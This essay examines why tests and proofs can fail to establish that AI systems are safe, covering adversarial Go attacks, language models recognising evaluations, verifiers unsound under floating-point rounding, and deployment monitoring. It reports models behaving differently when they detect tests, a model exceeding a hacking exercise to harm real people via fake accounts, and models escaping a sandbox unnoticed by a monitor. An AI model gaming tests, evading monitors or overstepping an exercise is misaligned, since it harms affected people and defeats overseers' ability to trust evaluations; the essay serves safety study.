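A model with a good record can also fail because someone looks for cases the record doesn't cover. KataGo, a program for the board game Go, learned from tens of millions of games against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of their games, though human amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger KataGo didn't respond to until too late. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help.

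KataGo was strong in ordinary games, but its opponents in those games had almost never tried to exploit this weakness. The rule of three applies only when cases arrive at random, and an attacker can choose the same losing case every time. A failure that would occur once in a hundred million ordinary games can therefore occur in nearly every game against the attacker.

Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training, the researchers put another version through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and they built a third around a vision transformer instead of the usual kind of network. The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training, but newly trained attackers beat the three versions in 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively. A tester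 who used only the known attacks would have concluded that the first two defences had fixed the problem.

Go is unusually favourable to a defender, since the rules are exact and a program can play millions of practice games with little computation. A public chatbot faces deliberate attackers daily, whereas the owner of a pedestrian detector may face few.

### Language models that recognise tests

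Unlike a pedestrian detector, a language model can infer what a text is for, so it can respond differently in tests and in real use. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of conventional tests, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

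Models also raise the possibility, unprompted, that they are being tested. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which summarizes its findings from testing new models before release. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that in 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, considered whether it was under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from showing almost no such recognition to nearly the American level within a few months.

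A model may recognise a test without writing this down, as Anthropic acknowledged about Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine the model's internal values during its behavioural audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the result from the company's published safety assessment. In 43% of transcripts, the tools linked a concrete choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

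The 96% and the 43% come from different tests and measure different things. A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or may decide that it is and behave no differently. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema complains that the company hardly estimates whether recognising a test makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

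### What a recognised test is worth

A model's ability to tell set-up situations from real ones supplies the cause that Ladkin's example lacked. "Avoids harm until it believes that the situation is real" is a version of grue, and a model with this ability can behave that way. Training may even encourage it. Developers reward good behaviour in situations they have set up, so a model that behaves well only in those situations can earn as much reward as one that always behaves well.

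Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 other cases. If it recognises 96% of tests, only the other 4% provide any evidence. To rule out this failure rate, testers would need 75,000 tests without a failure instead of 3,000. They would also have to assume that the unrecognised tests are otherwise typical.

A model that always misbehaved when it thought the situation was real would soon be caught if it sometimes mistook tests for real use. It would have only a 1.7% chance of passing 100 independent tests if it had a 96% chance of recognizing each one, but a 90% chance of passing if it had a 99.9% chance of recognizing each one. Passing the tests therefore loses most of its value as evidence over the last few percentage points of recognition, where the GPT-5.2 figures lie. However, GPT-5.2 was answering a direct question about finished transcripts,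 and a model may be worse at recognizing tests while it is working on a task.

Experiments show that a model can get better test results when it recognizes that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that a model did more covert harm when researchers removed its awareness of the test, and less when they added awareness. OpenAI also says that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

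Models can also behave less safely in tests than in real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests with how they handled similar ones in real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and substantially lowered it if the description was wrong. The gaps between tests and real work were largest in the models that most often guessed a test's purpose wrongly. This suggests that a model may ignore a warning in a safety test that it would respect in real work, because it mistakes the test for one of persistence.

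A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code.

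Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says it thought nothing was real.

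Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model has recognised the test. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test. Repeating the same exercise can't settle this, because both explanations predict good behaviour in it. They predict different behaviour when the model believes the situation is real.

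### The ideal network and the deployed one

A proof covers every input in its set, including any that the model would recognise as a test, but the model in use may differ slightly from the one the proof describes. Verifiers usually analyse an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers, whereas computers round, which was one of Hatfield-Dodds's complaints about verifiers.

The usual 64-bit format keeps 53 significant binary digits. Above 2^53, about 9 quadrillion, it can represent only even whole numbers, so a computer that rounds down turns 2^53 + 1 into 2^53. The result of a sum then depends on the order:

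(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 2^53 − 2^53 = 0

(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic, both orders give 1. A verifier that adds in the second order has no rounding error and can prove that the result is never below 1. A machine that adds in the first order violates this bound, even though it holds for the exact sum.

A network's layers consist largely of long sums, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the machine handles at once. Processors that divide a sum among many units may even change the order from one run to the next. Strictly speaking, therefore, only the ideal network always gives the same output for the same input.

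In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network and unsound for the deployed one. They showed that someone who controls the weights can make a network behave normally in one computing environment and completely differently in another. One such network recognised 98% of handwritten digits in some environments and almost none in others. They tried eight well-known verifiers, including some related to the competition winner, and each approved at least some of these networks.

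This is the grue problem again, with a change of computer in place of the date. A verifier can't detect the change because its mathematics doesn't include the computer. Calculating the bounds in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, since they would still describe the ideal network.

Szász and colleagues describe what a solution would need but do not offer one. If the machine always adds numbers in the same known order, a verifier that bounds each step in that order, with the same precision and rounding, is sound for the deployed network. If the order can vary, the verifier has to allow for the worst possible order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard. Developers would have to keep the environment fixed and include it in what they verify.

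### Checking the arithmetic that runs

How much rounding matters for a network that nobody has tampered with is a separate question. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, investigated this for a fast kind of robustness proof. Let m be the margin by which the winning class beats a rival, and let L be a limit on how fast this margin can change as the picture changes. If the picture may move by a distance of at most ε, the winner stays ahead when

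m > L·ε

Murray tested three image classifiers with a program, formally proved correct, that does this check in exact arithmetic. Some pictures passed the check even though the running network gave a different answer for a neighbouring picture. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the two pictures were at most about two millionths apart, far too close to matter. He found no picture that wrongly passed at the distances people normally use, with pixel values that a real image file can hold.

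The result was different when he altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors. The altered digit classifier still scored 98.33% on its test, down from 98.40%, and the program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. On the hardest of the three tasks, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false. The checking program couldn't distinguish the altered networks from the originals because they were almost the same in exact arithmetic.

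Lower precision also increases the errors. Companies often run networks in 16-bit or 8-bit formats to save time and memory. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray's counterexamples lay up to 0.009 apart, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1. That is about the same as changing one pixel by two of its 255 steps.

His remedy is to calculate a limit r on the effect of rounding and to require a larger margin:

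m > L·ε + r

The new check rejected every certificate that his counterexamples had refuted and, except on the hardest task, rejected few valid ones. It takes milliseconds per picture. Murray, with AI systems helping to write the proofs, proved the theory in Rocq, the proof checker that Sirman and colleagues used for their dosing controller, but nobody has verified the separate program that runs the check.

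Another approach is to verify the network's actual code with tools made for ordinary software. These tools model rounding exactly, so they can find errors that an analysis using real numbers misses. For example, some networks use the activation function x/(|x| + 1) because it takes less computation than other S-shaped functions. It never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic rounding can make it decrease, from 0.9375 at an input of 15 to 0.93749994 at an input about three millionths larger.

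Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave the right verdict for 11%, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. The largest networks in the collection had 170,000 parameters. Developers improved the tools considerably in response to earlier versions of the collection, so these figures may soon be out of date.

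Developers can currently get a fast proof about an idealized network that has no rounding, a proof that accounts for rounding in some simple designs, or an exact analysis of very small pieces of code. Ordinary rounding is a minor worry if the network is their own and its margins are comfortable. Someone who downloads a network from a stranger has more reason to insist on a proof that accounts for rounding.

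### Evidence from the model in use

Ladkin's rival statements make different predictions only after the sale, so only evidence from after the sale can separate them. A maker could hand over 100 cars first and watch how they behave. If the cars still avoid children, that is direct evidence against "until the owner takes possession". It isn't evidence against "until the thousandth owner takes possession", but for that statement to be true, a car would need some way to detect how many others the maker had sold.

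Developers of language models can get some of this evidence before release by sampling from real use. When Williams and colleagues replayed past conversations and had the model write a new reply, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the results as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would therefore have little chance of recognising this one.

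Replay is harder when a model works as an agent, because the files and websites it used have since changed, and an unreleased model shouldn't act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the responses of those systems, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model had to pick out the real session from a pair. At first it mistook the imitation for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. After the researchers gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services, the third model was wrong in 49.5% of pairs, about as often as if it had guessed. The method still can't show what a model will do with abilities or tools that didn't exist at the time of the original conversations.

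In a staged release, each prediction has to cover only the next stage of use. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a period without failures gives, by itself, only a 50% chance that the next period of the same length will also have none, but a 91% chance for a period a tenth as long. A developer who doubles the number of users at each stage should therefore be ready for a new kind of failure at any stage, though it would reach relatively few people. A staged release protects people only if the developer can withdraw the model quickly and the first failure is not catastrophic.

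The developer also has to notice the failure. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated, based on how users respond to it. The developer also needs regular counts of known problems. Suppose it samples 100,000 messages a week. If a type of misbehaviour normally occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, 20 or more cases would appear by chance in only about one week in 300, so a doubling stands out. If it normally occurs once in 100,000, two or more cases would appear by chance in about one week in four, and the developer would need a much larger sample to detect a doubling.

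A model's rate of misbehaviour normally changes somewhat even when the model stays the same, for instance because users bring different tasks in term time and in the holidays. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for the typical category of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. A rate that a developer measured in August may therefore be out of date by October.

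Monitoring is becoming less reliable for the most capable models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's summary, that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网's account, without writing out any steps for a monitor to read, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models.

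AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A clean monitoring record is so far better evidence against misconduct that takes many visible steps than against misconduct that takes few.

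Finally, developers have to repeat their checks after each update. New weights make a new function, and a change to an instruction, tool, processor or number format can alter behaviour even when the weights stay the same. Some checks are easy to repeat. Murray's program can recheck a whole test set on an ordinary processor, and a developer can replay stored conversations through the old and new versions and examine the replies that differ. A record of use without failures takes much longer to rebuild. If a model handles a million cases a day, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 million takes 300 days without a failure, so a developer who replaces the model every two months won't have such a record for any version.
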